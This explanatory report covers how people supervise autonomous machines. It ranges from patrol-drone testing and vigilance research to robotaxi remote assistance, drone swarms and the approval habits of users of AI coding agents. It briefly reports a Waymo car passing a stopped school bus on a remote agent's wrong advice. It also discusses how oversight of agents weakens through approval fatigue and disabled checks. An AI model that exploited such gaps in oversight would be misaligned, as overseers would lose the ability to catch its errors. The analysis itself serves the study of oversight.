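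Ordinary use won't quickly reveal that a drone fails to detect some intruders. If four intruders come each year and the drone detects half of them, the guard's log will show about two detections a year and no misses, unless somebody notices that equipment is gone.

A guard who spot-checks a random 5% of the recordings should soon notice faults such as a muddy lens or a corner that the drone never visits. But with four intruders a year, the reviewed recordings would contain a crossing only about once every five years. Reviewing recordings from times when another sensor went off would be a better way to find crossings.

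The more direct remedy is to create the rare event on purpose. Airports do this to their X-ray screeners with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded pictures of bombs, guns and knives to images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of these pictures look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. A screener who learns to recognise badly inserted pictures might score well and still miss a real gun. Similarly, a test in which someone walks up to the fence in a bright jacket gives little evidence about whether a crawling burglar would be detected.

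Nuclear sites in the United States test their perimeter alarms with people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants an alarm to detect anyone who weighs at least 35 kg, whether they walk, run, crawl, jump or roll. A draft of the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) recommends that testers find the weakest spot in each stretch of fence and try to cross there 30 times, favoring the approaches that are hardest to detect. It also suggests testing the stretches in random order and notes that bad weather can be a particularly good time to test.

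The design goal is a 90% chance of detection, with 95% confidence, and a score of 30 out of 30 meets it. If the alarm misses someone and the testers find no fault, they can add ten attempts and accept 39 out of 40, or add ten more and accept 48 out of 50. These extra chances lower the confidence to about 86%, because an alarm that detects exactly 90% of intruders has about a 14% chance of passing at one of the three stages.

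The draft also calls for a simpler test of every stretch at least once a week. The tester tells the alarm station beforehand, so the test checks the sensors but not whether the guards are paying attention. To test everything from the camera to the guard, a site has to surprise the guard without putting the tester in danger.

### A procedure for the patrol drone

The site can use test crossings to measure the drone's neglect tolerance by detection instead of progress. Suppose the drone has three control modes: manual, waypoint and autonomous. In the waypoint and autonomous modes, it sends an alert when its software recognises a person. In autonomous mode, it also chooses its own routes and changes its battery at a docking station. The figures below are invented.

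The site's managers first have to define a miss. If a burglar needs five minutes to reach the equipment and the guard needs three minutes to respond, a miss is any crossing for which the guard gets no alert within two minutes. A crossing can be missed because a radio message is lost or because the drone is at the wrong end of the fence.

Next, testers measure how detection declines while nobody attends to the drone. For each length of time unattended, they cross the fence 100 times at night, in typical weather and mostly at the fence's weakest spots. The table gives the number of crossings detected.

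| Minutes since the guard's last check | Manual | Waypoint | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| 10 | 24 | 98 | 97 |
| 20 | 21 | 96 | 97 |
| 40 | 26 | 81 | 96 |
| 60 | 22 | 35 | 92 |

The site then sets its limit. If it adopts the NRC's goal of 90% detection with 95% confidence, the drone must detect at least 96 of 100 crossings. The operator can therefore leave it for 20 minutes in waypoint mode and 40 in autonomous mode, but not at all in manual mode. These are safe intervals, except that the limit applies to the chance of missing an intruder who comes rather than the chance of a breakdown. The autonomous drone's score of 92 after an hour suggests that it may still detect more than 90% of intruders, but doesn't show this with 95% confidence.

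Autonomous mode can run alone for longer but still take more of the guard's time, because the guard also has to deal with alerts. If each check takes two minutes, checks take about 5.5 minutes an hour in waypoint mode and 3 in autonomous mode. Suppose the waypoint drone sends four unnecessary alerts an hour and the autonomous drone sends 12, because its changing routes bring new shadows and animals into view. If each alert takes a minute to dismiss, checks and alerts together take about 9.5 minutes an hour in waypoint mode and 15 in autonomous mode, which is an attention demand of 16% and 25% respectively.

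Both drones would also raise far more false and nuisance alarms than the NRC's design goal allows. The goal is no more than one of each per stretch of fence per day, the same limit as in the NRC's 1997 edition. For a kilometre of fence divided into ten stretches, that is 20 alarms a day, or less than one an hour.

Finally, the site compares the drone with a human guard who faces the same test crossings. Suppose a guard at a bank of fixed cameras detects 97 out of 100 crossings in the first 20 minutes, 93 in the next 20 and 89 after that. Two guards who swap every 20 minutes would meet the limit, but one of them would always be watching. The waypoint drone meets it with 9 minutes of human attention an hour, so delegating the job looks sensible. The answer could change if the guard detected 99 out of 100 all night, since the site would have to decide whether the extra detections justified a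 full-time guard.

A person and a drone can perform equally well on average but differ in where they fail. A person's lapses probably fall at different places on different nights, whereas the drone's software may miss the same dark corner every time. An intruder who discovers that corner can get in every time. Testing at the weakest spots therefore matters even more for a machine than for a person, and the site should repeat the tests after every software update.

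### How long can a person keep watch?

The guard's declining score in the example is based on a real effect, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published laboratory studies in which people detected fewer brief targets the longer they watched for them. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the decrement among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

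Watchers may miss more targets over time because they become less able to tell targets from everything else, or because they start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces these two main explanations to the early 1960s. False alarms help to separate them. Suppose a guard starts the night by reporting 90% of intruders and 10% of harmless shadows. If the guard later reports 80% of intruders and 5% of shadows, the guard has become more cautious but can still tell them apart about as well as before. If the guard reports 80% of intruders and still 10% of shadows, the guard's ability to tell them apart has declined.

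*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports that some researchers attribute much of the decline in vigilance to growing caution about reporting a target. If they are right, planted test events might keep a guard alert to the possibility of a real intruder. These tests would help less if the guard could no longer tell a person from a shadow. In that case, the guard might need a rest or a clearer picture.

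The decline can be modest in real work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of airport screeners whose detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when their workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that period. The NRC's draft suggests that nuclear sites compensate when guards have to watch a stretch of fence for more than 20 minutes.

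A 2% drop is a weak reason to replace a person, especially if an airport can rotate its staff. The drop may be larger at the solar farm, because a guard may look at an empty fence for months, while a screener has a new bag to judge every few seconds.

### How reliable does an alert have to be?

A site can also keep the guard at the screen and use software to point out possible intruders. Wickens and Dixon (2007) produced the best-known estimate of how often such an aid has to be right, using 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better or worse with an imperfect aid than without one, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to hurt performance than help it.

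Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis in *Separation Management*. They used the size of each effect, a better measure than its statistical significance, and dropped studies without a proper comparison. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they put the crossover at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, there would have been no crossover to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore much less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

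The accuracy threshold is also easy to misapply to rare events, because a system counts as right whenever it stays silent and nothing is happening. The waypoint drone sends four unnecessary alerts an hour, so scored minute by minute, it is right about 93% of the time. But over a year of eight-hour nights, it sends nearly 12,000 unnecessary alerts and about four real ones, so only about one alert in 3,000 is real. A drone that never sent an alert would score almost 100%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem when scoring software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. Its accuracy was above the 65% mark when they counted every correct silence, but below it when they counted none.

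The most serious limitation of these studies for neglect tolerance is that people always had the same raw data as the aid, so they could check its output and overrule it. A guard who is repairing a gate has no picture to look at, so passing the 70% mark doesn't show that an aid can be left unattended.

It isn't clear whether designers should prefer extra false alarms or extra misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and concluded that aids prone to misses harm performance. A flight experiment in Rein and colleagues' data suggests the opposite. It compared two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The one prone to false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures, while the one prone to misses lowered it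 by one standard deviation on one measure and seems to have raised it slightly on the other. But the aid prone to false alarms sounded in 80% of harmless cases, so the result may only show that people can't work with an aid that nearly always sounds.

People may also make poor use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if its errors were evenly balanced. They combined its judgement with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs, largely because they ignored the aid too often.

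An aid that starts out well can get worse without anyone noticing. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people looked for scratches on phone screens with an automated aid. After a training period, the aid's accuracy dropped by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. When the aid had been right 90% of the time, participants had a 50% chance of reporting a drop of about 4.6 points within 100 trials. For the same chance within 20 trials, the drop had to be about 16 points, though this is an extrapolation, since no real drop was larger than 10.

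A decline is hard to notice partly because the number of errors varies by chance. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% makes about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10, but an unchanged aid makes 15 or more about 7% of the time. People whose aid had started at 75% needed a drop of only 2.5 points to notice, but they also raised more false alarms. In Tan and colleagues' model, a typical participant with the 75% aid had a 31% chance of falsely reporting a failure within 100 trials, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. All of these people checked each screen themselves, so a guard who sees only the alerts would probably take longer to notice a decline.

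### Machines that judge their own competence

A drone would be easier to leave alone if it could warn the guard that it was likely to fail. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) define proficiency self-assessment as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure how well it can do a task in a given setting. In their running example, a robot fetches parts for a person building a gearbox. Before lifting a full bin, the robot warns the person that it will probably drop the bin.

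Such a warning is useful only if the robot's confidence matches its performance. One way to check is to plot accuracy against the share of tasks the robot refuses or passes to a person. Suppose a drone classifies 100 shapes near the fence and gets 10 wrong. If it refers the 20 shapes with the lowest confidence to the guard, and these include 8 of the 10 errors, its accuracy on the other 80 is 97.5%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 20 will include only about two errors, so its accuracy on the rest will still be about 90% and interrupting the guard 20 times will have achieved little.

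Norton and colleagues also describe a score that rewards correct decisions and penalises wrong ones, with a separate value for making no decision. Say a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 10 and a referral to the guard costs 1. If p is the chance that the drone is right, it should decide alone only when

p − 10(1 − p) > −1,

which means that p has to be above 82%. If a wrong decision costs 100 points, p has to be above 98%. A designer can't find the right threshold without first deciding how bad a missed intruder is compared with an interruption.

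Of the measures Norton and colleagues collect, the most relevant to neglect tolerance is forecasting time, the time between a robot's prediction of a failure and the failure itself. If a drone predicts that its camera will fog over in 20 seconds and the guard needs 30 seconds to respond, the fence goes unwatched for ten seconds. They caution that researchers haven't thoroughly tested some of these measures, and present the collection as a starting point.

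### Delegating with limits

A guard can choose a level of control between steering the drone and giving it the whole job. *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) discusses interfaces through which a supervisor can hand over a task in more or less detail, as a manager would to an employee. The guard might order a patrol of the north fence, or add that the drone should stay above 30 metres and get approval before following anyone. Goodrich and colleagues describe a related "playbook" style, in which a person picks a ready-made plan, assigns a group of robots to it and steps in if it fails.

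These interfaces make the machine easier to control, but the supervisor still has to find out whether it is doing its job well. Parasuraman and Miller warn that automation can add to people's workload and weaken their grasp of the situation. Adding software to watch the automation may not solve this. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems to work out how future supervisors should share tasks with software. They point out that automated monitoring, though tempting, gives the supervisor another system to monitor. If the solar farm installs software to watch its five drones, somebody also has to test that software, for example by disconnecting a drone's camera and seeing whether the guard gets a call.

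The level of autonomy can also change during the task. A drone whose confidence falls could slow down, fly closer to the fence or ask the guard to look at the picture. Hardin and Goodrich (2009) studied who should make such changes in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*. Participants supervised 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people in a wilderness. Searchers 30 metres apart covered ground quickly but had only a 50% chance of detecting an object they passed, compared with 90% at 6 metres apart. In one version, only the searchers could switch to the closer search, which they did when the supervisor confirmed that an item belonged to a missing person. In another, only the supervisor could switch them, and in a third, either could.

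Hardin and Goodrich conclude that shared control worked best overall. But in their first experiment, with 12 people, the type of control made no significant difference to the number of missing people found. The advantage appeared in a second experiment, with 18 people, after they had slowed the searchers down and halved their chances of detection, which they acknowledge made human input more important. The switch also depended on a person's judgement rather than the searchers' own confidence, so they didn't test how well confidence would work as a trigger.

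Their explanation of why a heavier workload did little harm is still useful for the drone. The searchers kept covering ground while some of their finds waited for the supervisor. If it can, a patrol drone that is unsure about a shape should likewise keep watching the rest of the fence while it waits for the guard.

### When the self-assessment is wrong

A drone whose estimate of its own ability is too low wastes the guard's time with unnecessary calls. If fog lowers the estimates of all five drones, the guard gets five calls at once, most of them perhaps unnecessary. Goodrich and colleagues warn that unwarranted changes of autonomy can cancel out the benefit of automatic switching, much as false alarms undermine a warning system.

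Overconfidence is more dangerous because the drone makes no call. It is also likely just when the drone is performing badly, since the same fault can affect both its detection and its confidence. Software trained on summer pictures might classify a burglar in white overalls as a snowdrift with 99% confidence. Refusing low-confidence cases would not catch this error.

A second sensor that works on a different principle can catch intruders the first one misses. The NRC recommends combining dissimilar methods of detection, so that an intruder has to defeat both. If a camera and a microwave sensor each miss 10% of intruders independently, together they miss 1%. Two cameras may do no better than one in fog, because fog obscures the view of both.

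The site also has to make sure that a drone that raises no alarm is still able to detect an intruder. The drone can send a message every minute to confirm that it is working, and the guard's computer can treat a missing message as an alarm. This would reveal a crash or a dead radio, but not a muddy lens, because the drone would keep sending messages. An intruder might also fake the messages, which is why the NRC wants alarm lines to resist someone playing back recorded signals.

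Test crossings are a better basis for setting the drone's alert threshold. If the software scores 96 of 100 testers above 0.3 for suspicion, the site can have it alert the guard to anything above 0.3. That threshold remains valid only while real intruders resemble the testers and the camera works as it did during the tests, so the site has to keep testing as the seasons change. The guard should keep checking the drone every 20 minutes, however high its confidence score, until test crossings show that it alerts the guard reliably enough to allow a longer absence.

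## How many drones and driverless vehicles does one person supervise in practice?

Driverless taxi companies employ people to help their cars remotely, and a few have published enough figures to compare with the fan-out formula. These companies have many more cars per helper than laboratory experiments had robots per person. The experiments that Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed gave each person between one and 20 robots, and the suggested limits were six and nine. The main difference is how often the machines need help: a robot in Crandall and Cummings' maze ran for less than a minute before it needed its user, while a taxi may drive for half an hour.

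### Cruise in 2023

The most complete figures are old and come from Cruise. In November 2023, a month after a violent collision led the company to ground its fleet, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote online that people were remotely assisting its cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban environments. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* cites a company spokesperson, who said that a car typically had a remote assistance session every four to five miles and that Cruise typically had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

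The share of time is the robot attention demand, so the fan-out is 1 divided by it.

| Share of time with remote help | Fan-out | Assistant's time taken up by 15 cars | By 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 30% | 40% |
| 3% | 33 | 45% | 60% |
| 4% | 25 | 60% | 80% |

Cruise therefore gave each assistant between 30% and 80% of the cars that the formula allows. That is sensible, since some hours are busier than average and assistants need breaks. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators do significantly worse when their workload exceeds 70%. Only the bottom right corner of the table is above that level.

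The distance between sessions allows a rough estimate of interaction and neglect times. Assuming a car averaged 10 miles an hour in city traffic, it would cover the 4.5 miles between sessions in 27 minutes. A session that took up 3% of that time would last about 49 seconds, leaving a neglect time of about 26 minutes. By this estimate, interaction took perhaps three times as long as in the maze, and neglect lasted about 30 times as long.

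These times probably understate what the cars could do alone, because some sessions may have covered problems that the car could have solved by itself. Cruise's spokesperson said that a car often started a session before it was clear that it would need help, for example when construction blocked its path.

A year earlier, GM Authority (2022) had put Cruise's reliance on humans at less than 1% of driving time, which implies a fan-out of more than 100. The company may since have moved its cars into harder traffic or changed what it counted, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the cars got worse. Without a definition of reliance, the two figures can't show a trend.

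Vogt also argued that the share was already too low for further cuts to save much money. If an assistant costs $30 an hour and serves 20 cars, remote help costs $1.50 per car per hour, and halving a car's attention demand saves at most 75 cents of that. A taxi company has much larger costs to cut, so it may stop trying to raise fan-out long before reaching the technical limit.

### Waymo in 2026

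Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, more than twice as many as at Cruise.

But many of those cars are charging, being cleaned or parked. Waymo also reported driving over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour across the fleet. If a car on the road averages 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are driving at once, or 23 per agent. That would be 34 per agent at 10 miles an hour and 17 at 20. By this count, Waymo's staffing may not have been very different from Cruise's, depending on whether Cruise's 15 to 20 cars were all on the road.

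The same figures give an upper limit on how much help a ride takes. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo provided over 400,000 rides, so agent time averaged at most 106 seconds per ride. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, attention demand is at most 4.4%. The real figure must be lower, because agents are sometimes idle and also do jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

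How much lower is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Without knowing how often this happens and how long each session lasts, nobody outside Waymo can calculate its fan-out.

The fleet has since grown. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, and Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reported more than half a million rides a week in November. The October fleet would be about 60 cars for each of February's 70 agents, but Waymo may well have added agents since then.

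These ratios also depend on whether they count only the agents on duty or all agents employed. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A fleet with 43 cars for every agent on duty therefore has about ten for every agent employed. A headline could give either figure as the number of cars one person supervises.

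### Why a large pool can run closer to its limit

Waymo pools its agents, so an agent who has finished with one car takes the next request from any car. Each agent can therefore handle a higher workload than they could with a fixed group of cars.

Suppose each vehicle needs attention 4% of the time, each visit averages one minute, and there are 20 vehicles for every assistant. The repair model with exponential times gives the following waits.

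| Assistants | Vehicles | Chance that a vehicle has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 71% | 115 seconds |
| 5 | 100 | 51% | 23 seconds |
| 70 | 1,400 | 4% | Under 1 second |

The ratio is 1 to 20 in every row, but vehicles with a single assistant wait nearly two minutes, while those served by the largest pool hardly wait at all. With 70 assistants, it is very unlikely that enough vehicles will need help at once to keep everyone busy. A small company that uses the same ratio as a large one could therefore leave its passengers stuck waiting for help.

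The table overstates how well a real pool would perform, because Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of request and not every agent can take every call. It also assumes that vehicles run into problems independently, but an event like the San Francisco power cut can overwhelm a pool of any size.

### What the person on the other end does

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Waymo's agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis. Waymo says they don't continuously monitor any vehicle and only answer questions that a car sends them. A ratio of one agent to 43 cars is much less remarkable if agents work this way than if each one watches 43 cars at once.

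The companies' replies to Markey, written in February and March 2026, describe several different jobs for remote staff. At the trucking company Aurora, remote staff can give only information or advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other letters in the same collection describe remote staff with the following powers.

| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
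| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle proposes |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and guide a car when it asks |
| Waymo | Give advice; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, move it short distances and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

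Waymo had used its 2 mph tool only in training. Both Waymo's and Tesla's rules limit direct control to very low speeds, at which a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone.

The same car can have a very different fan-out depending on what its supervisor has to do. For a car that runs for 30 minutes between problems, the fan-out is 361 if the person only has to approve the car's own plan, which takes five seconds. It is 61 if the person has to study the scene and suggest a path, which takes 30 seconds, and 11 if the person has to drive the car out of trouble for three minutes. If the person has to watch the road the whole time in case something goes wrong, the fan-out is 1, however rarely anything does.

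The job also determines how much a slow connection matters. Markey's office found average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and treats the spread as a serious risk. It could be one for remote driving, since in 300 milliseconds a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and four metres at 30 mph. But Waymo says its agents take "a matter of seconds" to answer, and they presumably spend most of that time reading and thinking, so another tenth of a second in transmission makes little difference to advice. It would be more useful to know how long the slowest 1% of answers take and what the car does in the meantime.

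All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles could drive safely without the remote staff. Aurora's trucks, for instance, should pull off the freeway if nobody answers. This makes a slow answer less dangerous, but the delivery is held up while the truck is stopped. The truck's neglect time is therefore long if the threshold is safety, but much shorter if the threshold is completing the delivery.

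A company can also adjust its fleet to its staff's workload. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In terms of the fan-out formula, it reduces the number of cars when attention demand rises, which is safer than assuming that demand will stay at its average.

### Requests are a poor measure of need

It is tempting to treat the time between a car's requests as its neglect time. That can be wrong in both directions.

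Waymo's cars send requests for help even when they can confidently proceed, and Waymo says in its letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. In these cases performance never dropped below any sensible threshold, so the request didn't mark the end of the neglect time. Waymo concludes that the raw number of requests isn't material to its system's performance. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo could address it by publishing how many requests the cars did not resolve themselves.

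Changes in the mix of requests don't show whether the total number has risen or fallen. Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Its cars have presumably become better at driving round such obstacles, but its staff could still be busier than before if the total number of interactions has risen for other reasons.

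The opposite error, in which a car doesn't detect a problem and so doesn't request help, is more dangerous because nobody will notice unless someone is monitoring the car. Nusca reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered an active construction closure. It was the second restriction of the year, following similar incidents in May. The cars in the closure may or may not have requested help, but a car that misclassifies a closed lane as open can drive into it without sending a request. Its neglect time would then look long in the request log, even though it would be short under a measure that took into account where the car was driving.

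Remote help can also make a car perform worse. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe suggestions, but this one accepted the agent's. In terms of the neglect tolerance model, the car's performance fell when a person attended to it.

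Nusca reports Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. The cars had agents available to help, so the figure doesn't establish how well they manage alone.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

Military researchers have put far more machines under one person. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held field exercises at urban training sites under its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) uses these exercises to examine whether supervising a mixed swarm of ground and aerial robots would overload its commander.

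According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commander selected a "play" and could make minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football, but didn't steer the vehicles. One play might send a dozen drones to surround a building, and software would work out where each should go.

Group commands like these make it possible for one person to supervise so many vehicles. At 15 seconds per instruction, commanding 100 vehicles one at a time would take 25 minutes, but commanding them in ten groups of ten would take only two and a half. The commander's workload then depends mostly on how many plays are running and how often one goes wrong, so the number of vehicles is a poor measure of workload without the number of groups.

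Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also used physiological sensors. Continuous measurement helps because a three-minute overload has only a 30% chance of coinciding with a report.

Adams says in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' estimated workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind.

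One trained person can command a swarm of this size through a mission. Whether this is safe depends on what might happen during those few minutes. A drone that hovers until its commander is free loses only some time, but one that needs a decision about a person in its path may not be able to wait, and a commander who is often overloaded will sometimes be overloaded when such a decision is needed.

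A swarm can also complete its mission without every vehicle being useful. OFFSET aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a small area, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams, 2023) describes how vehicles that got in each other's way could not carry out their tasks. Satellite positioning errors made the crowding worse by increasing the space each vehicle needed. Such crowding is an example of task saturation. Olsen and Wood's fan-out counts only active robots, so it should be compared with the average number of vehicles making progress, which could be well below 100.

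*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a more ambitious exercise with another OFFSET system, which tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. It followed exercises held about every six months at a series of training sites. Both systems had years of preparation and a staff of engineers. Olsen and Goodrich would count some of the engineers' work as interaction time, which would lower the fan-out considerably.

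### Delivery drones and the rule that is late

Delivery companies want one person to supervise many drones flying out of sight. The United States still approves this case by case, so there is no single national ratio of pilots to drones.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would cover package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses. Drones would fly at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites. Operators would need FAA approval for the area where they want to fly.

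Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, which had been under White House review since 10 July. The drone industry's trade association wants the rule published at once, with a way for companies that already have waivers to move to the new system.

The proposal is supposed to make operations "scalable", but *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, from the trade publication Autonomy Global, criticizes it for never defining the word. "Scalable" could mean that an operator may fly 50 drones at once, or only that it may cover a larger area. The people in charge would face very different demands in the two cases.

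A dispute over right of way is more relevant to how long a drone can go unattended. The proposal would sometimes give a drone priority over a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. The pilots' association AOPA objects and wants every drone to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, whether or not they are broadcasting.

A light aircraft at 100 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in 30 seconds. Someone supervising 50 drones could easily need that long to notice a conflict, find the right drone and give it an order, so the drone has to avoid the aircraft itself. A drone that can detect only aircraft that broadcast their position is dangerous, because it will miss any that don't. Adding more supervisors would not solve this, since they may not know about those aircraft either.

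Delivery companies can also have several operators share a group of drones. NASA and other aviation researchers write this as m:N, for m operators and N aircraft. This notation is better than a single ratio because 5:100 gives much shorter delays than 1:20, as the table of waits shows, even though both have 20 aircraft per operator. But when aircraft pass from one operator to another, someone must be clearly responsible for each aircraft at every moment.

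### Do regulators use neglect time?

US federal regulators don't set a neglect time for remotely assisted cars, and Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked the road safety regulator to investigate the companies' practices. The regulator has attached training and reporting requirements to an exemption that lets Zoox use remote guidance, but those requirements apply only to Zoox.

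The nearest equivalent is in the takeover rules for automated cars, which set how long a car must normally keep driving while it waits for a person to respond. These rules protect against a driver who responds slowly, but they don't limit how many cars can be waiting for the same person.

A law could easily set a maximum ratio of cars to assistants, but it would be hard to choose the right number. A limit of 20 cars per assistant would be needlessly strict for a company whose staff approve a plan once an hour, and far too loose for one whose staff drive cars remotely every few minutes. It would also treat one assistant with 20 cars the same as a pool of 70 assistants with 1,400 cars.

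Regulators could instead ask for the figures behind the ratio: how often a vehicle can't manage without help, how long the help takes, and how long the slowest responses take in the busiest hour of the year. Companies already collect much of this data. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but it regards the figures as trade secrets and refused to include them in a letter to Markey that might become public. A regulator could receive them in confidence, but it would still have to check crash reports and road closures to find the cars that needed help and didn't request it.

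## Does neglect tolerance apply to AI software agents?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running code or filling in web forms. A programmer can start several agents on different tasks, leave them to work and come back when they stop. This is much like supervising several robots, so neglect time, interaction time and fan-out seem like natural measures.

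Talamadupula, Srivastava and Kephart (2017), in *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions*, apply neglect tolerance to software agents and rate it for six kinds of work. Scheduling meetings and planning medical treatment rate high, personal finance and human-robot teaming medium, and booking travel and evaluating job candidates low. These ratings are judgements, not based on measurements. They also use "fan-out" to mean the communication load on the person, so travel booking can rate high for both attention demand and fan-out, whereas in the robotics formulas a high attention demand means a low fan-out.

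Studies from 2026 measure related quantities, such as how long agents run, when people step in and how well people check the results. None of these quantities is a neglect time, which would require measuring how an agent's performance falls while nobody attends to it.

### How long agents run

The most detailed figures on run length come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic timed each "turn" from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

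Turn length is close to what Olsen and Wood call activity time, and has similar weaknesses. An agent that finishes a small job in 45 seconds might have kept going for an hour on a larger one. A better model may have shorter turns because it finishes the same job sooner. Turn length also doesn't show how long the user neglected the agent, since they may have watched the screen throughout a 45-minute turn.

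A long turn also doesn't show that the agent was doing good work, since 45 minutes spent on the wrong problem still count as a 45-minute turn. Anthropic's data on its own staff are more informative. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people who work for an agent's maker may be unusually good at using it.

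Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true of the programming itself, but users may still have good reasons to keep runs short. They may want to catch a serious mistake early, or the result of a long run would be hard to check all at once.

### How experienced users check

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned these approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

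This is plausible, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Anthropic published the approval figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time was a very heavy user, averaging about five a day. These users may also have given the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction.

Turning off approvals may reduce supervision less than it seems to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to the requests. An agent that stops for approval every ten seconds has a very short neglect time, yet may have no effective supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who hand over more of their work lose the skills and awareness they need to step in, so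 reducing approvals won't by itself improve supervision.

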